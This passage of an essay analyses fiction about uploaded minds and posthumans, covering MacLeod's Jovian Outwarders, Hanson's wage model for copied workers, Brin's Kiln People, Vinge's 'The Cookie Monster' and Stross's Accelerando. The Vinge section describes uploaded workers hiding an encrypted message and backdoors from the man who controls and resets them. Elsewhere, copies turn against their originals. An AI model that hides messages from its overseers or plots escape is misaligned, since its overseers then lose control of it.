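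Hanson thought viruses had captured the ships, while Sullivan thought a Jovian had done it. If the viruses were left over from an earlier age, the Jovians who negotiated may have been honest and died for something they couldn't control. Even if a Jovian was responsible, the others may not have known. Allbery praised MacLeod for seeing that posthumans needn't all have the same intentions, which gives ordinary humans a chance to resist them. But minds with different intentions also differ in guilt, and a bombardment kills the innocent along with the guilty.

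So Ellen's warning comes true, but that doesn't justify what she does about it. Kara.Reviews, who found her "uncomfortably genocide-happy", disliked that she turns out to be right about everything. MacLeod could as easily have proved her wrong. John Grigg, who was thirty pages into the book when the list gave away the ending, described the version he would have preferred. In his version, the posthumans are noble but misunderstood. They sent the viruses to give humanity time to mature, and have secretly been protecting it from a worse enemy. Until the ships are captured, Ellen's evidence would fit his ending about as well as MacLeod's, because friendly Jovians and patient liars would both have stopped the viruses when asked. J. R. Molloy pointed out on the list that posthumans who could talk people into welcoming them would be more dangerous than those who couldn't.

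### Former humans as the enemy

Hanson hoped that living and trading together would keep people and uploads at peace, but MacLeod's fast folk live apart from humans and don't trade with them. They have a planet to themselves, think thousands of times faster than anyone outside it and need nothing that humans make. When the New Martians try to restore the connection through trade, their attempt gives something on Jupiter a way out.

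The dangerous superhuman minds in this story were once people, with parents, friends and presumably consciences, but this protects no one a few centuries later. Moravec, in his argument from competition, and Egan, in his stories of self-editing, had suggested that an upload's original character might not last. MacLeod added a population of such minds that passed through many fast generations, so even someone who had known the first Outwarders well would have little idea what their descendants wanted.

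The novels don't show that danger on its own, though, because the first Outwarders were slavers. Sullivan concluded that the Jovians are a threat because they come from "selfish and aggressive people", and added in brackets that he meant Extropians. Their hostility might therefore be a human vice that survived uploading. Hanson instead blamed how far they had departed from humanity. He argued that in MacLeod's book, machines that look and think like humans are all right, but uploads that abandon human form, surroundings, speed and styles of thought become "an evil horror".

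Sullivan's reading fits the whole series better. He pointed out that a fast mind friendly to humans had created the Solar Union, though *The Cassini Division* barely hints at it. He also described the first fast minds in history, in *The Star Fraction*, as "innocent and angelic". Those minds, which humans wiped out, had emerged from software and had never been people. In MacLeod's future, human ancestry doesn't show that a mind is safe, and may even be a bad sign, depending on whose ancestry it is. Whether uploads inherit human decency depends partly on who is uploaded first.

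### “The Rapture for nerds”

*The Cassini Division* is also usually credited with the best-known joke about the Singularity, which calls it "the Rapture for nerds." Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everybody else behind. The SF Encyclopedia credits the phrase to a character in the novel. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999) quoted the phrase the year after the novel was published.

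MacLeod may not have invented the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* says that he used it first, and Stross credited him in a 2008 interview quoted by Canavan (2008). The phrase came up again in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), a discussion with readers about the pair's new novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. One reader, Jef Poskanzer, remembered Ellen using approximately that phrase to mock the Outwarders. Stross replied that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where. Extropians made similar jokes about themselves. The technology magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that they called the coming decades "the technorapture".

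The comparison implies that believers in the Singularity expect a sudden event to free them from the body and from death. They expect it soon enough to benefit personally, and think they will be among the chosen because they understood what was coming. This is a fair description of some of Moravec's readers, and a good reason to check whether their dates are based more on hope than on evidence. It doesn't show that the dates are wrong, since people can correctly predict something they badly want.

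In the novel, the Outwarders really do leave their bodies, become godlike and take a planet for their heaven, and the people left behind have to live through the crash. Ellen is mocking the Outwarders for the selfishness of leaving, a meaning that the later, more general use of the phrase tends to lose.

### What readers made of the books

The Libertarian Futurist Society gave its Prometheus Award to *The Star Fraction* in 1996 and *The Stone Canal* in 1998, and made *The Cassini Division* a finalist in 2000. Broderick was amused that libertarians kept honouring novels with Trotskyist heroes. Sandberg thought the prizes well deserved. Monsen (1997) found the biography of Wilde in *The Stone Canal* true to life for any libertarian who had been through the 1980s. Allbery thought that neither of MacLeod's utopias would last among ordinary people, who want a government they can ignore.

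Critics disagreed most about Ellen. Shalizi couldn't decide whether she was "the savior of the human race, the biggest mass-murderer in history, or both", and enjoyed the book too much to care. Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod* warned readers not to take her for the author's mouthpiece, since he makes fun of her several times, including at the climax. Lias reported that MacLeod had publicly admitted to only one intentional moral, that posthumans should finish upgrading themselves before acting aggressively. According to Sullivan, MacLeod didn't believe in AI at all.

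Hanson took the book personally, telling the list that "People like us are clearly the bad guys." He accepted that outsiders often saw the list's members as less cultured and more selfish than other people, but denied that this would matter much. He thought it was a fantasy that a few nerds could conquer the world from an obscure laboratory, because large organisations depend on coalitions of many kinds of people, and broad social forces cause most change. Historical evidence mostly supports him. But his argument assumes that small groups stay small, and the Outwarders can copy themselves and their captives by the million, an ability Hanson himself had described in 1994.

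Lias complained instead that the posthumans, who supposedly have godlike intelligence, lose because they are weak and fail to see the attack coming. If he is right, the victory is the least useful part of the novel as a forecast, and people facing such minds shouldn't count on winning a war, even if they strike first. Broderick replied to Hanson that the evil uploads were only a kind of "botched first pass", and that MacLeod tries out different attitudes from book to book. Broderick also noted that *The Sky Road* changes the history so that the menace from Jupiter never arises, or at least comes later.

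## Kiln People and “The Cookie Monster”: copies as workers

MacLeod's Outwarders had to enslave people to get their copied workforce. In "If Uploads Come First", Hanson argued that copies could lower wages even if they were all free, paid and glad to exist. David Brin's novel *Kiln People* (2002) and Vernor Vinge's novella "The Cookie Monster" (2003) are about copies who work mainly for someone else's benefit.

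### From $60 an hour to $2

Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. If she doesn't care either way about having more people like herself around, she only has to ask whether the copy would find life worth living. The copy could practise law at once, without first going through childhood or law school, so she would find life worth living as long as the copy's fees covered a basic standard of living. The lawyer might agree even if the copy had to start out in debt for the computer she runs on.

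The same reasoning then applies to the next copy. Hanson expected uploads who accepted it to keep copying themselves until pay fell to the lowest wage any of them would take. Most uploads might refuse, but a few willing ones would be enough to drive pay down, provided they were too numerous to conspire to keep fees high.

For example, suppose that 1,000 lawyers earn $60 an hour each, that a copy costs $2 an hour to run (including repayments on her hardware), and that clients spend $60,000 an hour on contracts whatever the price. Each lawyer's hourly pay is then $60,000 divided by the number of lawyers.

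| Lawyers at work | Pay per hour | Left over after running a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60 | $58 |
| 2,000 | $30 | $28 |
| 10,000 | $6 | $4 |
| 30,000 | $2 | $0 |

As long as the last column is above zero, somebody can profit by making another copy. If clients wanted less legal work, pay would still fall to $2, but with fewer copies. The human lawyers would have quit long before then, since they can't live on $6 an hour. Nearly all the 30,000 would therefore be copies, and Hanson thought a large fraction of them could be copies of one woman. Clients would get thirty times as much legal work for the same money, all of which would now go to hardware.

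Hanson counted wages per piece of work, not per hour, so a copy who thinks twice as fast on a computer that costs twice as much is no cheaper per contract. How quickly copies can multiply matters more than how fast they think. In September 1996 Dan Clemmensen, a member of the Extropians list, asked why uploads should multiply any faster than ordinary people, and Hanson answered, "I presume that being digital, they are easily copied."

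### What could stop the fall

If a government allowed only 1,000 copies in the example, pay would stop falling at $30. But Hanson doubted that such a limit would hold without a world government or strong agreements between countries, and even then people might make copies in secret.

A family of copies could also limit its own numbers. Suppose one family controlled every uploaded lawyer and the thousand human lawyers stayed in the market. The family would make the most money with about 4,500 copies, at a wage of about $11, because each additional copy would reduce the others' total earnings by more than she earned herself. Hanson expected some families to centralise decisions about copying for this reason. The limit would hold only until a rival family also trained lawyers.

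A scarce skill would protect workers less than it does today, because it would stay scarce only if everyone who had it refused to be copied. If no upload knew a well-paid trade, lenders would pay for some to learn it. Hanson thought human workers would last longer in jobs that need a good body, so janitors would be safer than programmers. Humans might also keep an advantage where originality counts, since a thousand copies of one person tend to have the same ideas. New workers mostly learn a job by watching colleagues, which would slow the change at first.

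Who suffers from falling wages depends on who owns capital. Someone with only labour to sell would be ruined, but Hanson thought someone with shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer from the boom. He suggested that people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. If they failed to do this in time, governments could tax uploads and compensate the losers. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

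The weakest part of Hanson's essay is its claim that nearly everyone could be better off. This depends on people buying the right assets before they know they need them, or on politicians finding and compensating the losers afterwards. Hanson himself conceded that political systems often fail to make such deals, so a lawyer who loses work to uploads might never be compensated.

### Who gets copied most

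Pay might settle above $2 an hour. If the lawyer most willing to be copied insisted on $5, copying would stop at 12,000 lawyers. But Hanson expected this minimum to fall, because uploads who accepted less could make more copies. Before long, most uploads would descend from the few who were happy to be alive even when life was hard. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay.

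Selection would also work against uploads who made copies simply because they liked having them, since they and their many copies would soon be bankrupt. In the long run, selection would favor uploads who spent money only on things that raised their productivity, including just enough leisure.

They would also have an unusual attitude to death. Some copies would earn too little to keep their computers. Many people would refuse to make a copy that would face that risk. Others might think of it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because only the time since the last copy was made would be lost. Hanson expected the second group to take over.

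This is value drift without anyone editing a mind. The population's values would change even if every upload kept exactly the values she was scanned with. This drift weakens the argument that uploads are safer because they start out as people. They would all be people, but an employer or a neighbour would mostly meet the ones who minded hardship and deletion least, and there is no reason to think those uploads would be typical in other respects.

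Few people read Hanson's essay at first. McClellan (1995) reported in *Up, up and away* that the Extropians had about 360 paid members and that another 500 people followed the mailing list. The essay found more readers in June 2001, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website republished it. Hanson later expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em*.

### A clay body that lasts a day

The duplicates in Brin's *Kiln People* are clay bodies rather than software. A machine copies a person's "Standing Wave", a sort of physical soul, into a body fresh from a kiln. The duplicate, called a ditto or golem, has all the original's memories and lasts about a day. If it gets home in time, the original can "inload" its memories and remember both their days. Otherwise it dissolves into slurry and its experiences are lost. The hero, private detective Albert Morris, makes several dittos in a morning and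 sends them to work on different parts of a case.

Dittos come in colours that show what they are for. Grays can do most of what a person can, blacks are built for concentration, and the cheap greens and reds do chores. Horton (2024), in *Kiln People, by David Brin*, notes that low-quality golems do most of the dull work, so many people have no job and live on a dole called the "purple wage". In a comment on Slashdot's *Kiln People* page, a reader explains that the best janitor in the city makes fifty dittos every morning and collects fifty wages, so forty-nine other janitors lose their jobs.

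Hanson had expected janitors to be among the last workers replaced because his early uploads lack good bodies, but a ditto has a body that can do the work. The janitor's good fortune may not last, though. If a ditto's day of cleaning brings in $100, he would pay up to $100 for the clay. Universal Kilns makes all the clay, so it could raise the price until it took nearly all of his profit, and he would then gain much less from owning his copies. Competition among janitors would also push down the price of cleaning.

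### Why dittos go to work

A ditto gets no wages and has no rights. In the opening chapter, which appears on Worlds Without End's *Kiln People* page, one of Albert's green dittos flees a gang with slingshots into a square full of real people dining by the river. He has to bow and step aside for each of them, even though he is fighting for his life. Three young men stop him and demand his owner's code. One checks that he can afford the fine, which would go to Albert, and decides to break the ditto's neck for fun.

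The green keeps going partly because he hopes Albert will inload him. The young men know this and taunt him by asking who would want him back in that state. He also still thinks of himself as Albert. To stay calm while a stranger elbows him, he thinks of coffee and fresh muffins and tells himself that "I" will have them again. Then he thinks, "But that won't be me. Not exactly." As a cheap model, he can't even smell the coffee.

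The dittos may also have no choice about wanting to go home. Examined Worlds (2024) describes a built-in desire to return, but still argues that far more of them would run away than do in the novel. Since a ditto lasts only a day, one with a few hours left might reasonably prefer the chance to have its memories added to its original's. But that explains only the dittos who expect their originals to accept those memories.

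Most factory dittos have no such hope. Hal Finney, reviewing the novel for the Extropians list in April 2002, pointed out that workers make a golem in the morning, send it to the factory and let it die there, because nobody wants to remember another day on the assembly line. The golems know this and don't mind, which Finney (2002) found very disturbing. Brin hints that the fatalism is part of how golems are made, but Finney thought this only moved the blame to the maker, who has created a conscious being that wants to serve him and then die.

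Lee Corbin, another member of the list, complained the next day that none of the explanations for why dittos wouldn't mind was satisfactory. Hanson's argument explains it better than the novel does. If some people care much less than others about losing a day, and those people send out the most copies, most working copies will be like them. But this takes time and competition, and in Brin's world nearly everybody makes dittos only a few decades after the technology appeared.

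People in *Kiln People* also defend their treatment of dittos by saying that everyone takes a turn as both original and ditto. A man who elbows a ditto today will remember being elbowed as one tomorrow. Finney thought it immoral to justify hurting someone because people sometimes swap places. The defence is also factually weak, because originals remember only the dittos they chose to inload. According to the narrator, whom Brin makes more scrupulous than his neighbours, most people refuse the memories if they suspect that the ditto had a bad time. So a man who has sent ten thousand dittos to a factory, but has never remembered a shift or how it ended, might honestly believe that being a ditto is pleasant.

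Finney accepted one of Brin's reasons for denying dittos full rights, that a rich man with a vote for every copy could win any election. But he didn't think it justified more than denying them the vote. Groups in the novel campaign for dittos' rights, but according to Examined Worlds it does little to explore whether dittos are separate people. A gray who comes home in the evening and becomes part of Albert again arguably isn't a separate person, but it is much harder to say that of a golem who dies at the factory.

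### Dittos who refuse

A ditto that stops serving its original is called a frankie. Albert makes three dittos for the main case, two grays and a green for errands. The green is a poor copy and becomes independent, according to the Kirkus review of *Kiln People*.

In the novel, an accurate copy of a free man agrees to die for him by nightfall, and people consider the frankie defective because he refuses. Yet the frankie is the only one who behaves as most people would if they woke up with a day to live.

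The other rebel is much worse. Yosil Maharal, a researcher at Universal Kilns, goes missing, and according to Patheos, one of his own dittos has killed him. The ditto plans to imprint himself on the structure of the universe and become a god, which requires killing millions of people with a biological weapon. Maharal had the same ambition, but his conscience and fear held him back.

Anyone who trusted Maharal might have trusted his ditto for the same reasons. A slight loss of whatever had restrained the man was enough to make the ditto dangerous, whereas MacLeod's fast folk became dangerous through centuries of self-modification. Short lives are supposed to prevent this, since a ditto can't do much harm in a day. That safeguard works against Albert's green, but not against a ditto that has found a way to last longer.

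### A first day at LotsaTech

"The Cookie Monster" appeared in *Analog* magazine in October 2003 and won the Hugo Award for best novella the following year, according to Stack Exchange. Vinge was an early reader of Hanson's essay. He also knew the fiction, and two of his characters list stories that might explain their situation, including *Kiln People*.

Dixie Mae Leigh has just started in customer support at LotsaTech, a huge software company in the hills above Los Angeles, and plans to work her way up. Her best previous job was flipping burgers. After six days of classes, she has a desk by a window, nice colleagues and permission to spend an afternoon finding out how to make the company's speech program recognise Norwegian vowels.

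Then an insulting email arrives. The sender knows that she burned down a tree house when she was nine, which only her father could have told anyone, and hints at Building 0999. She marches there to find the sender. Victor, a fellow trainee, goes with her and says he is writing about the company for a student newspaper.

In Building 0999, graduate students on a one-day contract are marking an exam for Gerry Reich, a celebrated professor who also ran the tests that got Dixie Mae her job. One of them, Ellen Garcia, notices that she and Dixie Mae disagree about the date by a week. Dixie Mae's watch now shows Ellen's date, because it takes the time from whichever building it is in. Ellen first suspects that Reich drugged the customer support staff and gave them false memories of the classes.

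The theory fails at the next building, where people think it is August. They have spent a month studying a single hour of internet traffic for the U.S. National Security Agency. One of them is a second Ellen Garcia. The two Ellens share memories only up to the day they took Reich's recruitment test. Everybody took that test in the same hall, and several recall toilets that smelled like a hospital. The next thing they all remember is the bus to LotsaTech.

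The workers conclude that Reich scanned them in the hall and is running them as uploads. The customer support team works for one day after its training and is then restarted. The graders get a day and the spies three months. Each group's story makes sense on its own, and the workers see the pattern only when they compare them. Reich isolates people more strictly the longer they run, since they have more time to find mistakes. The graders seem to have working telephones, but Ellen realises that her calls that day reached only voicemail and a friend who had also taken the test.

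They find Rob Lusk and Danny Eastland behind a steel door at the top of the hill. Both men believe it is September 2011 and the first day of a year-long project. Rob is Reich's graduate student and has one year left to finish his doctorate. Reich has asked him to improve some astonishing new computer hardware, and he is desperate to meet the person who invented it. Dixie Mae taps him on the chest, suggesting that he invented it himself.

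### Why resetting pays

Restarting a worker from the same backup every time saves Reich far more than wages. The staff never go home, so he doesn't have to simulate their homes. They don't get bored, ask for a rise or become too experienced for the job. One copy of Ellen calls this arrangement "customer-support-in-a-box". He could also save a worker at the end of her training and rerun only the working day, so that the training ran just once. At a thousand times human speed, an eight-hour day takes less than half a minute.

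Victor has already explained that ordinary companies don't offer such good service because customers won't pay for it. Nobody would spend an afternoon on one man's Norwegian vowels at $60 an hour, but they might at $2. This extra demand keeps Hanson's copies employed as their price falls. In Hanson's market, competition passes the savings on to clients, but Reich has no competitors, so he can keep the other $58 an hour.

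Reich also never has to break a promise. Dixie Mae expects a career, her colleagues expect a party that evening, and Rob expects a doctorate, but none of them will be running when these things fall due. An employer who cheats living workers gets a reputation because they warn others. Reich can tell the same lie a thousand times because his workers are always hearing it for the first time.

People outside can't easily detect the fraud either. Some of the originals are presumably still going about their lives in Los Angeles, paid a little for taking a test, so nobody is looking for them. Customers receive excellent answers signed "AnnetteG", a name the whole team shares, and a follow-up question seldom reaches the same person. Even the workers would describe the conditions as good. They have tennis courts and a pool, and one man who has worked in customer support before calls this job heaven.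 Hanson had imagined pirates torturing stolen copies into obedience, but Reich doesn't need torture because workers on their first day are already eager.

Reich's control is limited because nobody in Vinge's story can read an upload's thoughts from outside. He can only watch the team's output, check whatever they write down, or send in a spy. His spy, Victor, tries to type a warning, but the women stop him before he presses the return key. Victor boasts that he will soon rejoin his body in Reich's laboratory with all his memories. The Ellens know enough of the theory to tell him that an upload can't be merged back into a brain, and that Reich must have staged the demonstration he saw. Victor presses a hidden switch to escape, but it probably just deletes him.

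Victor is in the same position as Albert's green, working for someone else because he expects to be remembered. Inloading is real in Brin's world, although the original may refuse it, but Victor's employer has made up its promise. A copy who had never yet gone home could not tell which kind of promise he had been given.

### A message to the next run

Resetting works best for jobs in which nothing needs to carry over, such as customer support. It suits research less well, because Reich wants each new Rob to build on what the last one discovered. He therefore has to give Rob the old results, disguised as someone else's work. Rob and Danny use this to smuggle out a "cookie", which they encrypt and hide in the research data. It is named after the small files that websites leave on a visitor's computer.

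They can't leave the key in the same place, because Reich might find it. Instead, they put it in the headers of the email to Dixie Mae, who is in a part of the simulation he has no reason to connect with them. The headers also contain the number of the last building, written in Mandarin, and the signal that opens the steel door, in a tapping code she invented as a child. They include insults in the email to make sure she comes. When Rob types in the key, he sees a message welcoming him to the 1,237th run of his life.

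The system began by accident. At the end of one failed year, Rob and Danny sent an obscene message to the company's help address. It landed in Dixie Mae's queue, and at the start of the next run she turned up furious. They asked her what else she had seen and improved the message for next time. The file is now almost a million megabytes and includes a list of secret ways into the system they had built for Reich.

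The repetition that makes the workers helpless also gives them a great many chances. Suppose such a lucky accident had only one chance in a thousand of happening in any run (an invented figure). Over 1,236 runs, the chance that it would happen at least once is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,236</sup> ≈ 0.71.

The copies need to succeed only once if they can save the result, while Reich has to keep the secret every time and doesn't know there is anything to look for. He could still win if he gets one improvement on his latest list of demands, which would let him edit uploaded minds slightly, enough to remove any memory that didn't fit the date. The Ellens fear that they would then no longer recognise the clues, so Rob and Danny must make enough progress to satisfy him without giving him that ability.

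Before she goes back to be reset, Dixie Mae helps write the next email. She had also written the earlier one, since no one else knew the secrets in it or how to make her so angry.

This is more a clever plot than a forecast. A real Reich could check whether customer support staff were wandering round the hillside, and a careful one would never let the groups share a landscape. The story still identifies a real weakness, because an employer who wants his workers to solve a long problem must let some record survive, and he can't fully check a record that only they understand.

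### Consent, ownership and pay

Hanson's lawyer agrees before anyone copies her, and the copy remembers agreeing. She has some reason to agree, since she thinks the copy's life will be worth living. Brin's characters agree in the same way every morning, but, as in *Permutation City*, the person deciding knows that a version of himself will stay at home. In *Kiln People*, a review for a Boston science fiction club, Olson imagines the ditto's first thought as "Oh, shit! I'm a copy today". Dixie Mae agreed to take a test and accept a job, and Reich treated that as enough consent.

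A factory ditto and a customer support worker have much the same life. Each wakes up with a person's memories, does a day's work and disappears without passing anything on. The main difference is that the ditto knows this. It may well be wrong to create somebody for such a life even if she accepts it, as Finney thought, but a worker who knows can at least refuse, as the green does, while Reich's system depends on nobody being able to.

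None of the copies gains much. The ditto belongs to the original, who takes its pay and may give it a share in his future by inloading its memories. Reich owns the computers, and no law protects his workers because nobody knows they exist. Hanson's copy owns herself, but pay has fallen to the cost of hardware, so she has nothing left after paying for hers. If she misses a repayment, she loses the computer she runs on and dies. Hanson also suggested that lenders might refuse credit to a whole family if one copy defaulted on purpose, which would give her relatives a reason to keep her working. In *Permutation City*, by contrast, copies who can't afford computer time can wait until it is cheaper.

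She does have the right to earn, borrow and own things. Hanson warned that treating uploads as property "might be especially unwise", because slaves have rebelled before. Reich's workers think a thousand times faster than he does. They are going through a thousand years of notes on his computer system, and they intend to come for him.

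## Accelerando: uploaded humans outcompeted by software corporations

The workers in "The Cookie Monster" know that one man, Gerry Reich, is responsible for their situation. In *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), by contrast, the worst rivals of uploads are companies that run entirely as software, with no person in charge. Most of these companies are not hostile to people, but they do more with a given amount of matter and energy than people can. By the 2080s, they and their descendants have taken most of the inner solar system apart to build computers.

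The novel follows three generations of the Macx family. Stross first published its nine chapters as separate stories in *Asimov's Science Fiction*, beginning with "Lobsters" in June 2001 and ending with "Survivor" in December 2004. The book came out in July 2005.

### A stomach circuit and a chain of assumptions

On 26 February 2001, a few months before "Lobsters" appeared, Stross forwarded to the Extropians list a message he had written the day before for a Usenet group about science fiction. Another novelist, Steve Stirling, had dismissed the Singularity there as a thinly disguised religious idea and pointed out that real-world growth curves level off. Stross agreed that some believers fell into the same trap as fundamentalists waiting for the Rapture, and that any one technology levels off. But he argued that new technologies keep starting, and that enough of their growth curves stacked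 on top of one another look like an exponential.

Stross then set out the argument for a Singularity as a chain of assumptions. The first were that thinking is a kind of computation and that somebody builds a program as capable as a person. That program could build others like it, and more hardware would make it think faster. Stross expected this stage to bring very rapid progress on hard problems, but progress that people could still follow. The "big leap of faith" was to assume that higher kinds of intelligence are possible and that the fast programs could build them. People would then understand events about as well as the cat purring on his mouse mat understood his message. He admitted that there was no evidence for these higher kinds of intelligence.

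Stross also cited the San Diego lobster experiment that had amused members of the list in 1999. He described it as apparently "the first actual case of uploading in practice", though it involved only a couple of neurons. That description is generous, because an upload in Hanson's sense reproduces a particular brain. The researchers had built an artificial replacement that could keep the stomach circuit's rhythm going, but it didn't record one animal's cells. The experiment did support the idea behind Moravec's button, that living tissue will work with an artificial part if the signals are right.

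### Lobsters ask for asylum

In "Lobsters", researchers in San Diego are uploading whole lobsters, one neuron at a time. Manfred Macx makes his living by giving away business ideas to people who then pay for his hotels and flights. In Amsterdam, he gets a phone call from someone with a comic Russian accent who claims to be a KGB AI and wants to defect. Manfred suggests that it put a complete copy of itself on the file-sharing networks so that nobody could ever delete it. The caller is horrified: "Am not open source! Not want lose autonomy!"

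Backups usually protect uploads in this fiction, but if anyone can download a backup, anyone can also run the mind it contains. Hanson's pirates had to steal a copy before they could abuse it, whereas Manfred's proposal would let anyone download one.

He hangs up and throws the phone into a canal. When the caller reaches him again, he learns that it is a group of uploaded spiny lobsters. They can talk because they absorbed an expert system, and they escaped through the website of a Moscow computer club. They want to get away from humans before the Singularity.

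Manfred finds the lobsters a job. Bob Franklin, an investor he has known for years through a closed mailing list, wants to build a self-replicating factory on a comet. Sending people would cost too much, the comet will soon be too far away to control from Earth, and nobody can write an AI good enough to run the factory. Hanson had expected uploads to fill this kind of gap. Franklin assumes he will buy the lobsters as intellectual property, but Manfred insists on an employment contract. Manfred has some leverage because that morning he patented the use of lobster-derived autopilots for spacecraft and gave the rights to a foundation.

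Pamela, Manfred's on-and-off fiancée, tells him that the owner of the laboratory that uploaded the lobsters is now uploading cats, and hopes to trade them to the Pentagon as guidance systems for bombs. Manfred asks how she would like to "wake up a thousand times, only to die again". Pamela replies that the kittens are only software, which somebody could always run again on another machine, so deleting them wouldn't be killing. But being able to restart a kitten makes its position worse, because it can be made to die repeatedly. The first Copy in *Permutation City* suffered in a similar way when his maker woke him several times to the same panic.

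Franklin doubts that the uploaded lobsters, ten million simulated neurons attached to some language software, can feel anything. Manfred argues that the law will treat later uploads as it treats these. He doesn't try to prove that the lobsters can feel. Six other companies are working on uploads, none has thought about their legal status, and the first human ones are only a few years away. If the lobsters can be owned, uploaded humans, including Franklin, may one day be owned too.

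This is a good argument to use on an investor, because it appeals to his own interest and doesn't depend on what lobsters feel. It is less good as a prediction about courts, because judges already distinguish people from animals without much difficulty and could easily go on doing so after both had become software. The contract also gives the lobsters a job rather than rights. They get it because they can do something useful that no other program can do yet, and nobody offers one to the kittens. By the next decade the lobsters are running a mine on an asteroid.

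### Amber's other self

Manfred and Pamela marry, divorce and have a daughter, Amber, who runs away to Jupiter in her teens and becomes queen of a small state there, the Ring Imperium. In the 2040s she stays at home and sends a copy of herself to investigate an alien device orbiting a dim star nearly three light years away. The copy travels with a few dozen other uploads in a ship the size of a drinks can.

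When the copy returns after twenty-eight years, she finds that her original's son is suing her. The original had married Sadeq, a theologian whose own copy was on the ship, and had a child, Sirhan. Then the Ring Imperium went bankrupt, and the original died to escape her creditors. Sirhan wants nearly twenty years of child support from the copy, who has never met him and doesn't remember marrying his father.

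The courts make every restored copy liable for debts that its other versions ran up. Without some such rule, people could borrow heavily, kill themselves and return from a backup owing nothing. Interest also runs on home time, so that nobody can shrink a debt by taking a fast ship, on which less time passes. The sums grow alarmingly. In an earlier chapter, an Italian minister expects the economy to grow by more than 20 per cent a year. At that rate of interest, support of $100 a year for twenty years (the $100 is an invented figure) comes to

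100 × (1.2<sup>20</sup> − 1)/0.2 ≈ $18,700,

although the payments themselves add up to only $2,000. Amber can't even afford bodies for her crew, and Sirhan is waiting for the bailiffs to repossess her mind.

The rule makes sense when someone borrows money and is then restored from a backup made before the loan. But Amber's copy left before the marriage and the debt, and had no say in either. It would be fairer to hold both versions liable for debts from before the copying, and each liable only for her own debts after it. A dishonest borrower could still give the money to her copy and then die, but courts can already recover gifts that debtors make to cheat creditors. Hanson had imagined lenders refusing credit to a whole family of copies when one defaulted, and Stross turned this pressure into a law.

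Sirhan has his own complaint about copying. His mother, Amber, "kept hitting the reset switch" in the hope that he would turn out better, so he lived from the age of two to seventeen several hundred times before his eighteenth birthday. She apparently thought that he would forget the rejected childhoods, as Reich's workers forget their days at LotsaTech, but his main self had kept a record of everything. Amber was a parent rather than a pirate or a crooked employer. She had grown up without brothers or sisters and, as Sirhan says in her defence, knew no other way to raise a child.

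### Companies with nobody in them

The companies that later displace humanity begin as a joke in "Lobsters". Microsoft has been broken up, and the resulting companies have automated their legal departments. These companies create subsidiaries and swap ownership so fast that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company it names no longer exists.

Manfred builds similar companies himself. In "Troubadour", the second story, Pamela's divorce lawyer wakes him with a question about one of them. Manfred explains that three other companies serve as its president, secretary and chair and own all its shares, and that their regulations are written in Python code. The chain of companies doesn't lead to any human being the lawyer could sue. Manfred has several thousand companies like this one.

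Manfred wants to use these companies to replace markets with a planned economy, and takes the idea to Gianni Vittoria, an Italian minister and former professor of Marxist economics. Gianni finds it elegant, and thinks computers could in principle have allocated goods without a market since the 1980s. But he rejects the plan because companies that don't need people must not be allowed to direct them. Otherwise, he says, Manfred will have "enslaved people to an abstract machine". Manfred replies that the market is also an abstract machine, and a bad one.

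Gianni would rather take things out of the economy. Nobody pays for the air they breathe, he says, and uploads shouldn't have to pay for processor time. That would have spared the poorer Copies in *Permutation City* most of their troubles. But air is free because there is more of it than people can breathe, while uploads who can copy themselves could use any amount of computing. Gianni's policy would therefore need a limit on copying, which he doesn't mention. Marszalski (2021), a scholar of the novel's economic models, points out that every school of economic thought from the mercantilists onwards has started from scarcity. Gianni hopes to abolish it, and the later chapters suggest that this was possible for only a few decades.

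Manfred correctly tells Gianni that humans will be "obsolete as economic units" within a couple more decades, and says he wants to make everybody rich before then.

### Economics 2.0

By the 2070s a group of algorithms called Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism. In a market, the prices buyers are willing to pay determine who gets what. Economics 2.0 allocates resources directly, with less waste. Stross never explains the algorithms, but according to a guide for newcomers to Saturn, where many humans take refuge, a society that uses them is richer, but nobody can truly take part without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The guide also lists signing contracts with anyone who has had the surgery as legal but stupid, along with giving bank details to the son of a Nigerian minister.

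The guide doesn't describe the surgery. The best clues come from the aliens Amber's copy meets on her voyage, who run an older, similar economy. One of them, a software company, lists the faults of human minds, including "poorly optimized circuitry" and slow senses. It also considers individuality "an unnecessary barrier to information transfer" that lowers the efficiency of a capitalist economy.

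The company has a point. A human trader keeps her thoughts private, decides slowly and wants to be the same person tomorrow, so other traders have to guess what she wants and bargain over it. If the system could read her wishes directly, copy her useful skills into other minds and discard the rest of her, it could allocate its resources with much less waste. She could take part on those terms only by giving up most of what makes her a separate person. Su Ang, one of Amber's crew, raises much the same problem about the simulated worlds they find. Many of these can't run a human mind, so a visitor would have to be converted to a new type of logic, and "by the time you did that," she asks, "would you still be you?"

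*A Book*, a review of the novel, questions whether such an economy would be incomprehensible to human minds. Egan's argument about his old Amiga supports this doubt, since a person with enough time and paper might follow any single trade. But, as with Egan's flesher and a hostile polis, the understanding would come too late, because a trader who needs a week to understand even a simple offer will have lost it. By the 2050s some uploads in the novel have barely reached 2049 in their own experience, while others have lived through nearly a million years.

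Stross claims that the minds around the Sun differ from human minds in more than speed. He compares a person trying to understand them to a tapeworm, which has about a thousand neurons, listening to its host's conversation. That comparison relies on the leap of faith he described in 2001, but humans could be displaced without it, simply because they are slow and expensive.

### Why the planets go

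In the 2030s, nine billion humans supply 10<sup>28</sup> MIPS (millions of instructions per second) of the solar system's thinking and processors supply 10<sup>33</sup>, so people do about one part in 100,000 of it. The processors' total doubles every twenty million seconds, or a little under eight months. Ten more years at that rate would bring nearly sixteen doublings and reduce the human share to about one part in 5.6 billion.

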